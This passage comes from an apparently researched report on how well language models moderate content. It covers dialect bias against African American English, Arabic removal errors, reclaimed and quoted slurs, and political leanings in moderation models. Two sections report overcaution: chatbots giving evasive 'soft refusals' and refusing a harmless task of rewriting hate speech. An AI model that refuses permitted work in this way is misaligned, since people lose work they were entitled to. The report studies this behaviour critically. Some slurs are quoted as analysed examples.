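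Two other comparisons test language models on real tweets, but for sentiment or emotion rather than rule violations. Roy and Javed (2025), in *NLP Bias and African American English*, set out to compare older sentiment tools with the language models GPT-OSS and Gemma. A model that mistook "I'm dead" for sadness would fail such a test, but no post would be removed as a result. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) has better labels than most of this research, because only African American annotators fluent in AAE judged the tweets with many features of the dialect. It reports false positives from both GPT-based and older BERT-based models. However, the labelled sample had only 875 tweets, and detecting anger in a post is different from deciding that the post breaks a rule.

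### Covert dialect prejudice

A language model can also be biased against a dialect's speakers without using a slur or mentioning race. Valentin Hofmann, Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Dan Jurafsky and Sharese King showed this in *Nature* in 2024. They adapted the matched guise, a sociolinguistic method in which people hear recordings in different dialects or languages and judge the speakers. As the University of Chicago's *AI is biased against speakers of African American English, study finds* explains, the researchers gave models short texts in AAE and Standard English and asked them to describe someone who would say each one. The models, which included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, chose more negative traits for AAE, such as "lazy" and "dirty".

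When the researchers asked directly about African Americans, the newer models were positive. Training with human feedback had apparently taught them to avoid open racism but barely changed their reactions to dialect. Companies have "just gotten better at the things that they've been critiqued for," Kalluri says in Stanford HAI's *Covert Racism in AI*. The prejudice affected the models' decisions as well as their descriptions. According to Science News Explores' *ChatGPT and other AI tools are full of hidden racial biases*, models that read an imaginary murderer's tweets chose the death penalty about 28% of the time when the tweets were in AAE and 23% when they were in Standard English.

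Later models still judge African American English (AAE) more harshly than Standard English. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4 on 2,019 pairs of tweets. Each pair had a real tweet in AAE and a crowdworker's translation into Standard English. The models rated every tweet from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, including politeness, rudeness and aggression. All three rated the AAE versions worse on average.

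The researchers measured each gap by dividing the average difference between paired scores by the standard deviation of those differences. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. When the models were given one tweet at a time, most gaps were small or medium, and the gap in "articulate" scores was between 0.59 and 0.69. When they were given both versions together, the gaps generally grew, by an average of 52% for DeepSeek-V3. Moderators usually judge posts one at a time, so the smaller gaps are more relevant, but the larger ones could matter if a platform used a model to rank posts for human review.

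Naming the dialect had helped Sap and colleagues' annotators, but it did not reliably help the models. It narrowed the gaps for two of the models when they saw single tweets but widened them for two when they compared versions. However, Sap and colleagues also told annotators that some words are harmless in the dialect, which these prompts did not do. A platform could put that explanation in its policy. Asking the models to be fair often narrowed the gaps, but the results varied from one run to the next. Kondapally and colleagues also trained Llama to give both versions of a tweet the same scores. With single tweets, this narrowed the gap for about half the traits but widened it for rudeness and aggression, which are probably the most important traits for moderation.

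A worse rating for rudeness would probably matter most under a vague rule such as "be respectful". But some of the measured gap may come from the translations. If a crowdworker changed "his ass" to "him", a model that penalizes swearing in any dialect would rate the translation as more polite.

The studies of AAE are also less independent than they may seem. Sap and colleagues, Davidson and colleagues, Ghimire, and Roy and Javed all used a set of tweets or a dialect detector that Blodgett and colleagues published in 2016. Hofmann and colleagues and Kondapally and colleagues used pairs made from the same tweets. These tweets are at least ten years old, and the researchers who made the pairs kept only tweets that the detector classified as AAE with 99.9% confidence. The results therefore describe strongly marked AAE in old tweets, and may well be different for a 2026 post that includes only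 an occasional "finna".

### Why chatbots may refuse dialect speakers less

One experiment seems to contradict these findings. Haq and Saldías asked two chatbots to complete about 2,200 sentences on race, religion, gender and politics. Some requests were in African American English or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. Others were in Standard English, with or without a short introduction such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive". Haq and Saldías concluded that users get better service by sounding like members of a group than by saying they belong to it.

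One of the chatbots, Qwen, never refused. The other, Gemma, openly refused only 38 times but gave 1,705 evasive answers, which Haq and Saldías call soft refusals.

| Request to Gemma | Soft refusals | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|
| Standard English, user says he is Black | 630 | 29% |
| Standard English, user says he is white or Singaporean (two groups combined) | 848 | 19% |
| AAE | 116 | 5% |
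| Standard English, no introduction | 95 | 4% |
| Singlish | 16 | 0.7% |

Requests in African American English (AAE) drew far fewer evasive answers than requests that stated a Black identity, but slightly more than requests in plain Standard English. Only Singlish clearly drew fewer than both. Much of the effect of stating an identity seems to come from having any introduction, since white and Singaporean users who introduced themselves also received many evasive answers. Haq and Saldías blame safety training that reacts to words like "Black". But many of the answers they counted as evasive were requests to "provide the full prompt". The chatbot may have been confused, because it had received fragments such as "Criticism of anarchism mainly focuses on claims of". The researchers also wrote the dialect themselves with a language model's help, and their AAE request began, "Yo, I'ma need some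 help wif this".

Even a real drop in refusals would not show that moderators treat dialect fairly, because the same model could refuse AAE speakers' requests less often and remove their posts more often. Chatbots learn to refuse from examples of dangerous or delicate requests, probably most of them in Standard English, so a request with unfamiliar phrasing may not resemble those examples closely enough to trigger a refusal. A moderator judges whether a post breaks a rule, and if its training has linked features of a dialect with hostility, the same phrasing makes removal more likely.

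A model may refuse a task even when it has judged the text correctly. Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, asked nine language models to rewrite hate speech so that it was no longer hateful. The models often refused this harmless task, especially when the original was very toxic or attacked a nationality, religion or political ideology. A model that refuses for this reason has presumably recognised the hate speech, and its mistake is refusing to rewrite it. A moderator that only labels text would not make that mistake. The models refused less often with the multilingual data than with the English data, but that does not mean they would wrongly remove fewer posts in other languages.

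### Arabic and other languages

The best-known error rate for a language other than English is 77%, for Arabic posts flagged as terrorist content. It comes from internal Facebook documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked, but news reports disagree about whether humans or algorithms made the errors. MPR News' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021) attributes them to human moderators, most of them Moroccans who struggled with Arabic's 30 or so dialects. *Facebook Is Everywhere; Its Moderation Is Nowhere Close* attributes them to algorithms, dates the document to December 2020, and adds that a Facebook spokesperson called the figure wrong. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026) also attributes the errors to algorithms.

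MPR News writes that moderators flagged inoffensive Arabic posts as terrorist content 77% of the time, but the reports do not clearly say what the 77% is a share of. Taken literally, it is a false positive rate, meaning Facebook flagged about three of every four harmless Arabic posts, which is hard to believe. More likely, 77% of the flags were wrong, a precision of 23%. That would still be terrible, but it could be true even if Facebook left nearly all harmless Arabic posts alone. The figure is also six years old and describes human or automated moderation from before Meta's change to language models.

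Later evidence also suggests that Facebook removed many legitimate Arabic posts. The Intercept (2022) reported that the consultancy BSR found Meta had deleted Arabic posts about the May 2021 violence in Israel and Palestine at a far greater rate than Hebrew ones. This does not necessarily mean that Meta wrongly deleted Arabic posts at a higher rate, since posts in the two languages may have broken the rules at different rates.

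Researchers led by Walid Magdy analysed almost 450 deleted Arabic Facebook posts about the 2021 conflict and concluded that more than half should have stayed up, according to the University of Edinburgh's *deleted Facebook posts on Middle East conflict broke no rules* (2025). Precision for these posts was therefore below 50%, while Meta reported over 90% for Facebook as a whole in 2025. The comparison is rough because these few hundred disputed deletions all concerned one war and may not represent all Arabic removals.

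Language models can also be prejudiced against dialects of other languages. Kondapally and colleagues describe a study by Bui and colleagues in which models associated some German dialects with more negative traits than Standard German.

A test of toxicity ratings was more reassuring. In *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2024) had three small language models rate the same statements in 60 varieties from ten groups of languages. The average difference between a model's accuracy on the standard variety and its accuracy on the dialects was about 4 percentage points. For Arabic, the difference was between 1 and 4 points, depending on the model.

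But similar accuracy can hide different mistakes. If a model wrongly flags ten more harmless statements in a dialect and correctly flags ten more hostile ones, its accuracy stays the same while more speakers lose legitimate posts. The models also agreed with human ratings only about half the time. The test covered nine varieties of Arabic, but a translation program wrote all of the Arabic statements, so the results cannot show how the models would judge posts written by Moroccans or Iraqis.

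## Can a model tell a reclaimed or quoted slur from an attack?

In November 2021, an Instagram account devoted to queer stories in Arab history and popular culture published an Arabic post about homophobic slurs, which Meta wrongly removed. The Oversight Board's *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022) reversed the removal because the post reported and condemned other people's use of the slurs and also used them positively. Three moderators had judged the post hate speech, according to the Oversight Board's *Reclaimed Term in Drag Performance*.

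A slur's meaning depends on who says it, to whom and why, and a post may reveal none of this. A model that sees only the sentence "The dyke at number 12 has painted her door pink" has to guess whether the woman who lives there posted it as a joke for her friends or a neighbour posted it to tell hostile readers where to find her.

People have legitimate reasons to write a slur besides reclaiming it. They may be quoting someone, as in "He called me a dyke and drove off." Counter-speech, which answers abuse, often repeats part of it, as in "Calling her a dyke doesn't make you right." Satirists imitate bigots to mock them. Quotation and counter-speech usually contain verbal clues, such as "he called me", so a careful reader can often recognise them from the text alone, but reclaimed use and satire may contain no such clues.

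Meta allows people to use slurs about themselves or in an empowering way, but only when the intent is clear. The Oversight Board's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) describes five posts from 2025 that Meta removed and later restored. In one, a transgender drag queen on a Greek podcast used a slur for gay men to describe their own walk and clothes. In another, an Ecuadorian called a friend "my cholo", which can be an insult to Indigenous and mestizo people or a term of affection. A third, a video from India, told the story of Udaiya Chamar, a 19th-century revolutionary whose name includes a caste slur. These cases show which posts are difficult to moderate, but they can't tell us how well language models handle them because the Board does not say whether people or software removed the posts.

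### An audit of nine systems

Chance and Chang tested the models on 300 English posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, "bitch" and the f-slur, an insult for gay men. Members of the communities concerned had labelled the posts for an earlier study, *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026). Chance and Chang used the majority label for each post, which classed about 59% of the uses as reclaimed and the rest as derogatory.

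They compared these labels with the judgments of nine systems. Four were built for moderation: OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard. Four were general-purpose models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and WildLlama. The ninth was Perspective API.

Cohen's kappa measures how much two sets of labels agree beyond chance. If *p*ₒ is the share of posts on which they agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, then kappa = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ). Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for anything worse. Suppose a model calls half of the 300 posts reclaimed. It would match the annotators on half of the posts by chance, since 0.59 × 0.5 + 0.41 × 0.5 = 0.5. If it matched them on 65%, its kappa would be (0.65 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.30.

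The systems' kappas ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across the three slurs, with the highest agreement for "bitch". For the n-word, nearly every system had a negative kappa, and the best, Llama 3.1, reached only 0.04. A system that called every post reclaimed would have been right 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation did better, and only after Chance and Chang added definitions to the prompt.

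WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post. Its overall accuracy of 37% implies that it also flagged about nine in ten of the derogatory posts, so its flags didn't help to tell the two apart. Models built for moderation did not consistently do better than the general models they are based on. ShieldGemma did better than Gemma 2, but Llama Guard 3 and Llama 3.1 were almost tied.

The comparison is fairer to some systems than to others. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard cannot label a slur as reclaimed or derogatory, so Chance and Chang counted every flag as "derogatory". But a post can reclaim a slur and still contain a threat, and WildGuard's developers designed it to spot harmful requests to chatbots. Its result shows what would happen if a platform used it to filter posts, but not that it misinterpreted the slurs. The paper also describes Omni-Moderation as returning only scores, yet reports labels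 and written explanations from it.

### Adding definitions to the prompt

Chance and Chang then tried to correct the models by explaining the difference between reclaimed and derogatory use. The explanation improved results for GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation and Gemma 2 but worsened them for Llama 3.1 and WildLlama.

The prompts in the paper's appendix make these results harder to interpret. The annotators were asked to assume that each author belonged to the group the slur targets. The first prompt didn't mention the author, so the models answered a different question from the annotators, which may account for some of the low agreement. The second prompt asked the model to act as an expert in sociolinguistics, to assume that the author was a member of the group and to apply the definitions. Any of these changes could have caused the improvement or the harm.

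ShieldGemma scores posts against a written policy, so it needed a different method. Chance and Chang added a statement to the policy that reclaimed language is not a violation, and ShieldGemma's F1 score rose from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest gain in the audit. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of reclaimed posts that the system recognised and the share of posts it called reclaimed that really were. But a system that called all 300 posts reclaimed would score about 0.74, so a higher F1 does not necessarily mean better judgment.

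The added statement mostly did not help ShieldGemma tell reclaimed slurs from derogatory ones. It lowered the average probability of a violation by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. For the n-word the two drops were almost equal, at 0.15 and 0.13, and for "bitch" the probability fell further for derogatory posts. The averages imply that the statement helped only with the f-slur. Otherwise ShieldGemma flagged less of everything, much as if Chance and Chang had raised its threshold. A platform that made this change would remove fewer reclaimed posts but also leave up more attacks.

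The definitions changed the models' explanations more reliably than their decisions. Words from the definitions, such as "camaraderie" and "pride", became common in the reasons for calling a post reclaimed. "Reclamatory", which appeared only in the second prompt, became one of the most characteristic words in the reasons for calling a post *derogatory*. An author who received such an explanation might see the prompt's wording repeated without learning why the model decided against the post.

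Chance and Chang conclude that no prompt can correct Llama Guard 3 or WildGuard. This may be too pessimistic for the Llama Guard family, since Majumdar and colleagues greatly reduced a later version's false flags by giving it Bluesky's policy.

### Community members disagree too

The annotators' majority view is a weak standard for judging the models, because the annotators barely agreed with one another. Chance and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but works for more than two people. On whether a use was reclaimed, alpha was 0.21 for "bitch", 0.10 for the f-slur and −0.03 for the n-word. The models did best on "bitch", where the annotators agreed most, and worst on the n-word, where they agreed no more than if they had labelled at random. A different handful of annotators might have produced a different majority, so no model could be expected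 to match it.

Each slur had only six to nine annotators, recruited through networks for Black people, queer people and women in AI. Some disagreements came from differences in what they knew. One reader recognized a reference to Beyoncé in the tweet "bitches want a lemonade moment so bad", while another thought it was nonsense. Other disagreements were about the words themselves. For example, a trans interviewee did not reclaim the f-slur because they thought of it as belonging to gay men. Chance and colleagues argue that such differences are real and should not be averaged away as errors. If they are right, a rule that allows "reclaimed" slurs is often vague even to the people it is meant to protect.

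There is better evidence that older software treats the n-word harshly. Chance and colleagues asked annotators whether they would want a moderation model to report each post, first if its author belonged to the group the slur targets and then if the author did not. They compared the share who said yes with Perspective's score for an attack on identity. For the n-word, the average gap was 0.42 when annotators supposed the author was Black and 0.14 when they supposed otherwise, so Perspective's scores were closer to their judgments of outsiders. Perspective gave no n-word post a score below 0.40.

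### Quotation, counter-speech and satire

Philosophers distinguish using a word from mentioning it. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word, while "'Bananas' has seven letters" mentions it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could make this distinction in replies to hate speech and misinformation. One reply repeated the claim that Jews are born greedy in order to trace it to medieval stereotypes.

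GPT-4 wrongly called 8.9% of the replies to hate speech hateful and 10.2% of the replies to misinformation false. It made these mistakes on 15.8% of the replies where it had failed, in a separate test, to recognise that the reply was only mentioning the harmful words, and on 4.5% of those where it had recognised this. GPT-4 flagged 12.2% of replies to hatred of Jewish people but only 1.2% of replies to hatred of women.

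Gligorić and colleagues also report that replies with quotation marks were flagged more often. That would be perverse, since the marks show that the words are someone else's. But the hate speech percentages are consistent with a sample of only seven such replies, two of which GPT-4 flagged.

In this case, explaining the distinction between use and mention worked. Gligorić and colleagues gave GPT-4 a definition and examples and told it to reason step by step. The share of counter-speech it called hateful fell from 8.9% to 1.6%, while the share of real hate speech it caught fell only from 80% to 78%. GPT-4 got better at telling the two apart, whereas most of ShieldGemma's gain was not an improvement of this kind. One likely reason is that the text itself contained the evidence, since readers can see from a phrase like "the charge that" whose claim follows. The worked examples may also have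 helped, and Chance and Chang did not try any.

The replies to hate speech were easier to classify than most posts on a platform because experts had written them. Ordinary users answering abuse may quote it without quotation marks and add an insult. Some people also quote a slur because they enjoy repeating it, and Gligorić and colleagues warn that a model trained to allow mentions could allow these too.

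Chance and Chang's audit included a harder version of this task. They asked the models that could write explanations to choose which of eight contexts, including quotation, counter-speech and sarcasm, best described each slur. The table shows how often the models matched the annotators.

| Model | Without definitions | With definitions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35% | 40% |
| Omni-Moderation | 30% | 39% |
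| Gemma 2 | 25% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 | 23% | 30% |
| WildLlama | 28% | 5% |

Random guessing would score about 12%, so most of the models could identify context to some degree. WildLlama scored so poorly because it assigned nearly everything to three of the eight contexts. The annotators also agreed little about context, with an alpha of 0.22 at best, so these scores probably understate how often the models gave a defensible answer.

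The evidence about satire is mostly anecdotal. *Moderating Harm* (2025) compared versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude with human reviewers on YouTube comments. GPT flagged "Can't sing for nothing!!!!", and Claude and Gemini flagged a joke that another user "ain't even real". The reviewers found both comments harmless, but the comments are closer to teasing than satire. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), a study of commercial moderation services, lists slurs in non-hateful or exaggerated contexts among its types of false positive.

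A better example is a post in Chance and colleagues' collection that strings together slurs and "durr" noises to imitate a neo-Nazi who thinks he is a free thinker, then condemns people who talk that way. Perspective's score was 0.62 higher than the share of annotators who would have reported the post if its author belonged to the targeted group. The post's last sentence made the satire clear. A satirist who left that sentence out would depend on readers knowing the account.

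### Telling the model who is speaking

If the speaker matters so much, a platform could tell the model who is speaking. Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, tested this with a dataset called QueerReclaimLex. They took tweets by people who listed non-binary pronouns in their profiles, turned them into 109 templates and filled the gaps with eight slurs. For example, "I wish I had another queer coworker" became several sentences that differed in one word.

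Six transgender and non-binary annotators judged the posts, with two people rating each one. They considered 15.5% harmful if the author belonged to the group the slur targets and 82.4% harmful if not. Part of this gap came from the instructions, since most of the criteria for harm applied only to outsiders. But the instructions also made the task clearer. The annotators agreed on 83% of posts when they assumed the author was in the group, far more often than Chance and colleagues' annotators did on reclamation.

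Dorn and colleagues then gave three language models the same definition of harm. One version of the prompt added only that an in-group member had written the post, which helped GPT-3.5 somewhat but did not help LLaMA 2. Another version also included four worked examples with explanations. The published precision and recall imply roughly the following results for posts by in-group members.

| Model | Harmless posts wrongly flagged | With identity and examples | Harmful posts caught | With identity and examples |
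|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 81% | 37% | 97% | 90% |
| LLaMA 2 | 70% | 21% | 90% | 78% |
| Mistral | 38% | 11% | 65% | 28% |

With the extra context, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 2 became much more accurate, while Mistral became lenient about everything. The models also depended less on which slur a sentence contained. All three are long out of date, and even the newest model in Chance and Chang's audit is from 2024. A current leading model might do considerably better on both tests, but neither study shows whether it would.

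The paper claims that models did worst when the text itself showed that the author belonged to the group, for instance by saying "some of us". No model's F1 score exceeded 0.24 on these 464 posts. But the reported figures are consistent with only about 15 of these posts being harmful, and when harmful posts are that rare, even a modest false positive rate lowers precision, and therefore F1, sharply. GPT-3.5 wrongly flagged about 60% of the harmless posts in this set, compared with 81% overall. That is still very high, but the lower rate suggests that the model made some use of the clues.

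Real platforms seldom know who belongs to which group, so they would have to guess or ask. Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues (2026) organised a research competition, described in *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026*, that gave entrants tweets with LGBTQ+ terms and, in one part, the tweet authors' profile descriptions. In *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026) had a language model guess from the tweet and profile whether each author seemed to belong to or support the LGBTQ+ community. They trained a second model on these guesses and combined it with an ordinary classifier.

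The combined system reached an F1 of 0.85 in Italian and 0.70 in Spanish, averaged over reclaimed and other uses. Always answering "not reclaimed" would have scored about 0.45, so a model trained on suitable examples can recognise many reclaimed slurs. But adding guesses about affiliation did not improve on the ordinary classifier, which also saw the profiles. In development tests the combined system did slightly worse, though the difference could easily be chance.

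Even a correct guess about whether the writer belongs to the group a slur targets would not settle every case. Dorn and colleagues' annotators found some posts by group members harmful, often because the writer was using the slur against someone else. And "my cholo" was affectionate because of a friendship that no profile would show.

Guessing also requires the platform to keep inferences about people's sexuality, gender or race, which could endanger them if the data leaked or a hostile government obtained it. Tedeschini and Fasulo acknowledge problems of privacy, consent and stereotyping, and say they used the labels only for training. Chance and colleagues reject predicting authors' identities altogether because it supports surveillance.

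A platform could ask users whether they belong to the group a slur targets instead of guessing, but answering could still expose them. The drag performer in the Oversight Board case, whose caption used a form of the f-slur, was willing to explain that they were queer and trans, and wanted the post restored because it helped them get bookings. Someone who has not come out would have to tell the platform or risk losing the post, while a harasser could quickly make the same claim falsely.

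## Are unpopular opinions removed because of the model's own leanings?

Removal rates alone can't show whether a moderation model is biased against an opinion. Suppose a news site removes 3% of the comments that oppose immigration and 1% of those that support it. The model might be biased against opponents of immigration, or the site's rules might forbid some common arguments against immigration, such as claims that people of a certain nationality are prone to crime. Opponents might also use slurs more often, in which case even an impartial moderator would remove more of their comments.

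Anyone can check whether the rules disfavour a view by reading them and asking what a perfectly accurate moderator would remove. People from both sides could label a random sample of comments, without knowing which ones the site had removed, to find out whether one side breaks the rules more often. Testing the model requires comments that differ only in opinion, such as "We should admit far more refugees" and "We should admit far fewer refugees." If the rules allow both and the model removes one more often, it is applying the rules unevenly. Public disputes, such as those over the No Kings and Lula accounts, rarely produce this kind of evidence.

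### A ban on an unpopular scientific claim

Facebook changed its rule on claims about the origin of COVID-19 twice in 14 months. In March 2020, Facebook left conspiracy theories about the virus's origin to fact-checkers because they did not directly cause physical harm, according to *Combating COVID-19 Misinformation Across Our Apps* (Facebook, 2020). *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* (Rosen, 2020), a post that the company kept updating, describes the two later changes. On February 8, 2021, after consulting the World Health Organization and others, Facebook began removing claims that COVID-19 was "man-made or manufactured". It warned that it might also remove groups and accounts that repeatedly shared banned claims. On May 26 it lifted the ban, citing "ongoing investigations" into the origin of the disease.

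For three and a half months, a moderator who removed a post saying that scientists had made the virus was enforcing Facebook's rule correctly, and the removal would have counted as correct under any measure of precision. Facebook did not say in May that the claim was true. One can still argue that the ban was reasonable given the expert advice at the time, but if it was a mistake, the people who wrote the rule were responsible for it.

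Bad enforcement may have added to the rule's effect. AFP's *Facebook reverses ban on content suggesting Covid-19 is man-made* (2021) describes the ban as covering posts that suggested the virus came from a laboratory. Facebook's announced wording was narrower, covering claims that the virus was man-made. A natural virus can escape from a laboratory studying it, so someone who wrote "A researcher may have caught it from a bat sample" had not called it man-made. Removing that post would have extended the rule to a different unpopular theory.

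A platform that puts its policy in a language model's prompt could quickly impose or lift a ban on a theory by adding or deleting a line. But even after the ban is lifted, the model might still remove posts supporting the theory under a general rule against false claims, if most of the text it was trained on describes the theory as debunked.

The political argument over such rules has continued since the pandemic. Douek expects the backlash against moderating medical claims to last for the foreseeable future (*The Politics and Perverse Effects of the Fight Against Online Medical Misinformation*).

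### Unequal suspensions under neutral rules

Conservatives in the United States have long complained that platforms suspend them more often. In October 2024, Mohsen Mosleh and four colleagues offered an explanation in *Nature* that does not require bias. They studied 9,000 politically active Twitter accounts from the 2020 presidential election. According to The Hill's *Social media suspensions may be linked to misinformation, not platform bias*, accounts that had shared #Trump2020 were 4.4 times as likely to have been suspended as those that had shared #VoteBidenHarris2020. But pro-Trump and conservative users also shared significantly more links to low-quality news sites.

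This explanation would be weak if left-leaning fact-checkers had decided which sites were low-quality. Mosleh and colleagues therefore also used ratings from politically balanced groups of ordinary people and from Republican-only groups, and the difference remained. David Rand, a co-author, told MIT Sloan that "even a completely politically neutral policy" against low-quality information would penalise conservatives more. Tech Policy Press reports a similar pattern outside the United States. In a 16-country survey, liberals shared fewer falsehoods about COVID-19 than conservatives.

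A later study, *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025), used Community Notes instead of fact-checkers. Community Notes is X's system for letting users flag misleading posts, and a post counted as misleading only if users with diverse views agreed that it was. By this standard, 2.3 times as many misleading posts came from Republicans as from Democrats, although Republicans were not meaningfully overrepresented among X's users.

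These studies show that unequal suspensions are not enough to prove bias, but they don't show that moderation was fair. Suppose two parties each write 10,000 posts, and 400 of Party A's posts and 100 of Party B's break a rule. A model that catches half of each party's violations and removes no legitimate posts takes down 200 posts from A and 50 from B, a ratio of four to one. A second model catches the same violations but also wrongly removes 1% of A's legitimate posts and 0.5% of B's. Its totals are 296 and about 100, or roughly three to one. The second model is biased against Party A, yet its removals are split more evenly than the first model's.

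Mosleh and colleagues' findings are also weak evidence about language models in particular. They studied Twitter suspensions around 2020, before platforms used today's models for moderation, and the quality of the news that people linked to. A language model that judges an argument by its wording could make quite different mistakes.

### Seven systems judge the same sentences

In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) used sentences that differed only in the group they were about. Each hostile sentence combined "All" or "Some" with one of 125 groups and one of more than 50 hostile phrases, often followed by a call to act against the group. A sentence calling Christians "a plague on society" therefore had counterparts about Muslims, Republicans and "woke people". Including positive and neutral sentences, the collection had about 1.3 million.

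They tested seven systems: Perspective API, the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral, and the general-purpose models Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3. Each system scored text from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more hateful text or greater confidence that it was hateful. Here are the average scores from six of the systems for hostile sentences about two groups.

| System | "Woke people" | Christians |
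|---|---|---|
| Mistral's moderation service | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Perspective API | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.42 | 0.81 |

All six gave higher scores to hostility towards Christians. Definitions of hate speech usually cover religion but not political outlook, which explains this more simply than a conservative leaning would. The averages across all seven systems fit this explanation: 0.82 for sexual orientation, 0.79 for race and 0.74 for religion, but only 0.56 for ideology. In addition, some of the "hateful" sentences are ordinary political opinions, such as "Some rich people are a drain on the system", for which a low score seems right.

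The disagreement between systems is harder to dismiss. For 98 of the 125 groups, the systems' average scores had a standard deviation above 0.2. Some of that spread arises because the moderation services return a degree of confidence, while the general-purpose models rated severity from 1 to 10. The services also flag sentences at different thresholds, above about 0.63 for Mistral's and about 0.40 for OpenAI's, so a large gap in scores doesn't always mean a different decision.

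Fasching and Lelkes gave the models no platform policy, and their main prompt asked for a rating "for hate speech" without defining it. They had tried ten prompts beforehand, some with definitions, and each model's answers stayed much the same while the models still disagreed with one another. This suggests that each model learned a fairly stable standard for hate speech in training. Two sites with the same vague rule could therefore remove different posts because they use different models. Sites that use the same model would make the same mistakes.

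The positive and neutral sentences, such as "All [group] are great people" and "Some [group] have beliefs and values," are a better test of over-enforcement. On positive sentences without slurs, most systems' average scores were below 0.02, but Perspective and Mistral's moderation service averaged about 0.1. Fasching and Lelkes call these results false positive rates, but an average score is not the share of sentences flagged. With an average of 0.1, Mistral's service could have flagged at most about 16% of the sentences (0.1 / 0.63 ≈ 0.16), and possibly far fewer.

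Mistral's service gave average scores above 0.1 to praise of Republicans, blind people and white-collar workers, so this was hardly a partisan pattern. It gave much higher scores, above 0.99, to praise of white nationalists or members of the Ku Klux Klan, while OpenAI's service gave such praise 0.03 or less. For praise of "alt-right members", Mistral's service averaged 0.957 and GPT-4o averaged 0.000. Either result could be correct, depending on whether the platform bans praise of such groups.

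The same problem affects positive sentences that contain slurs. Those with the most severe anti-Black slur averaged 0.616 across the systems. For racial slurs, and especially anti-Black ones, Claude's averages ranged from 0.855 to 0.998, while those of OpenAI's service ranged from 0.018 to 0.142. Fasching and Lelkes treat such sentences as implicit hate speech, so by their standard Claude was right and OpenAI's service failed to detect it. A platform that allows affectionate uses of slurs might reach the opposite conclusion about some of them. The study had no human ratings to settle this, but the Annenberg School for Communication reports that Fasching and Lelkes are now comparing the systems' results with people's perceptions of hate speech.

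### Models with political personas

A prompt can also give a model a political leaning. Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* by having six models play invented characters from a set of 200,000. The models first took the Political Compass Test in these roles. This 62-item questionnaire places people on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from authoritarian to libertarian. The researchers then chose 400 characters with extreme positions for each model and had the model judge posts or memes as those characters.

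Adding a persona changed overall accuracy little for most models. Qwen2.5-32B, for example, judged 80.8% of text posts correctly without a persona and 81.3% with one. The exception was a small model that judged memes, whose accuracy fell from 63.8% to 57.3%.

Accuracy stayed similar, but the kinds of mistakes the models made changed. The published figures imply roughly these rates for the three models that judged text.

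| Model | Persona | Harmless posts wrongly flagged | Hateful posts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Authoritarian right | 18% | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Libertarian left | 20% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Authoritarian right | 17% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Libertarian left | 19% | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Authoritarian right | 20% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Libertarian left | 24% | 84% |

The libertarian-left personas caught more hate speech but also wrongly flagged more harmless posts, much as they would with a lower flagging threshold. The two effects roughly cancelled out in the accuracy figures. Civelli and colleagues conclude that left-leaning personas flag more, but with Qwen2.5-32B, authoritarian-left personas flagged slightly fewer posts than authoritarian-right ones (28.2% versus 29.1%).

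Another test used 688 Reddit posts that attacked political groups. The largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, tended to recognise more of the hate speech when the target shared its persona's politics. Left-wing personas recognised 61% of the hate speech against left-wingers, compared with 41% for right-wing personas. For hate speech against right-wingers, left-wing personas recognised 63% and right-wing personas 76%. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, left-wing personas flagged more hate speech than right-wing personas did against every group, including right-wingers.

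Personas with similar politics also agreed more often. On the political posts, the average kappa for Llama 3.1 70B was 0.58 between personas in the same quarter of the political compass and 0.41 between those in different quarters. On the general collection of posts, the figures were 0.88 and 0.84, so politics mattered much more when the posts were political.

The University of Queensland's *How AI bias can creep into online content moderation* (2026) quotes the team's leader, Gianluca Demartini, as saying that the models judged "criticism directed at their ideological in-group more harshly". But the political test used only hate speech posts and measured how many each persona missed, so it cannot show whether a left-wing persona would remove a civil argument for lower taxes.

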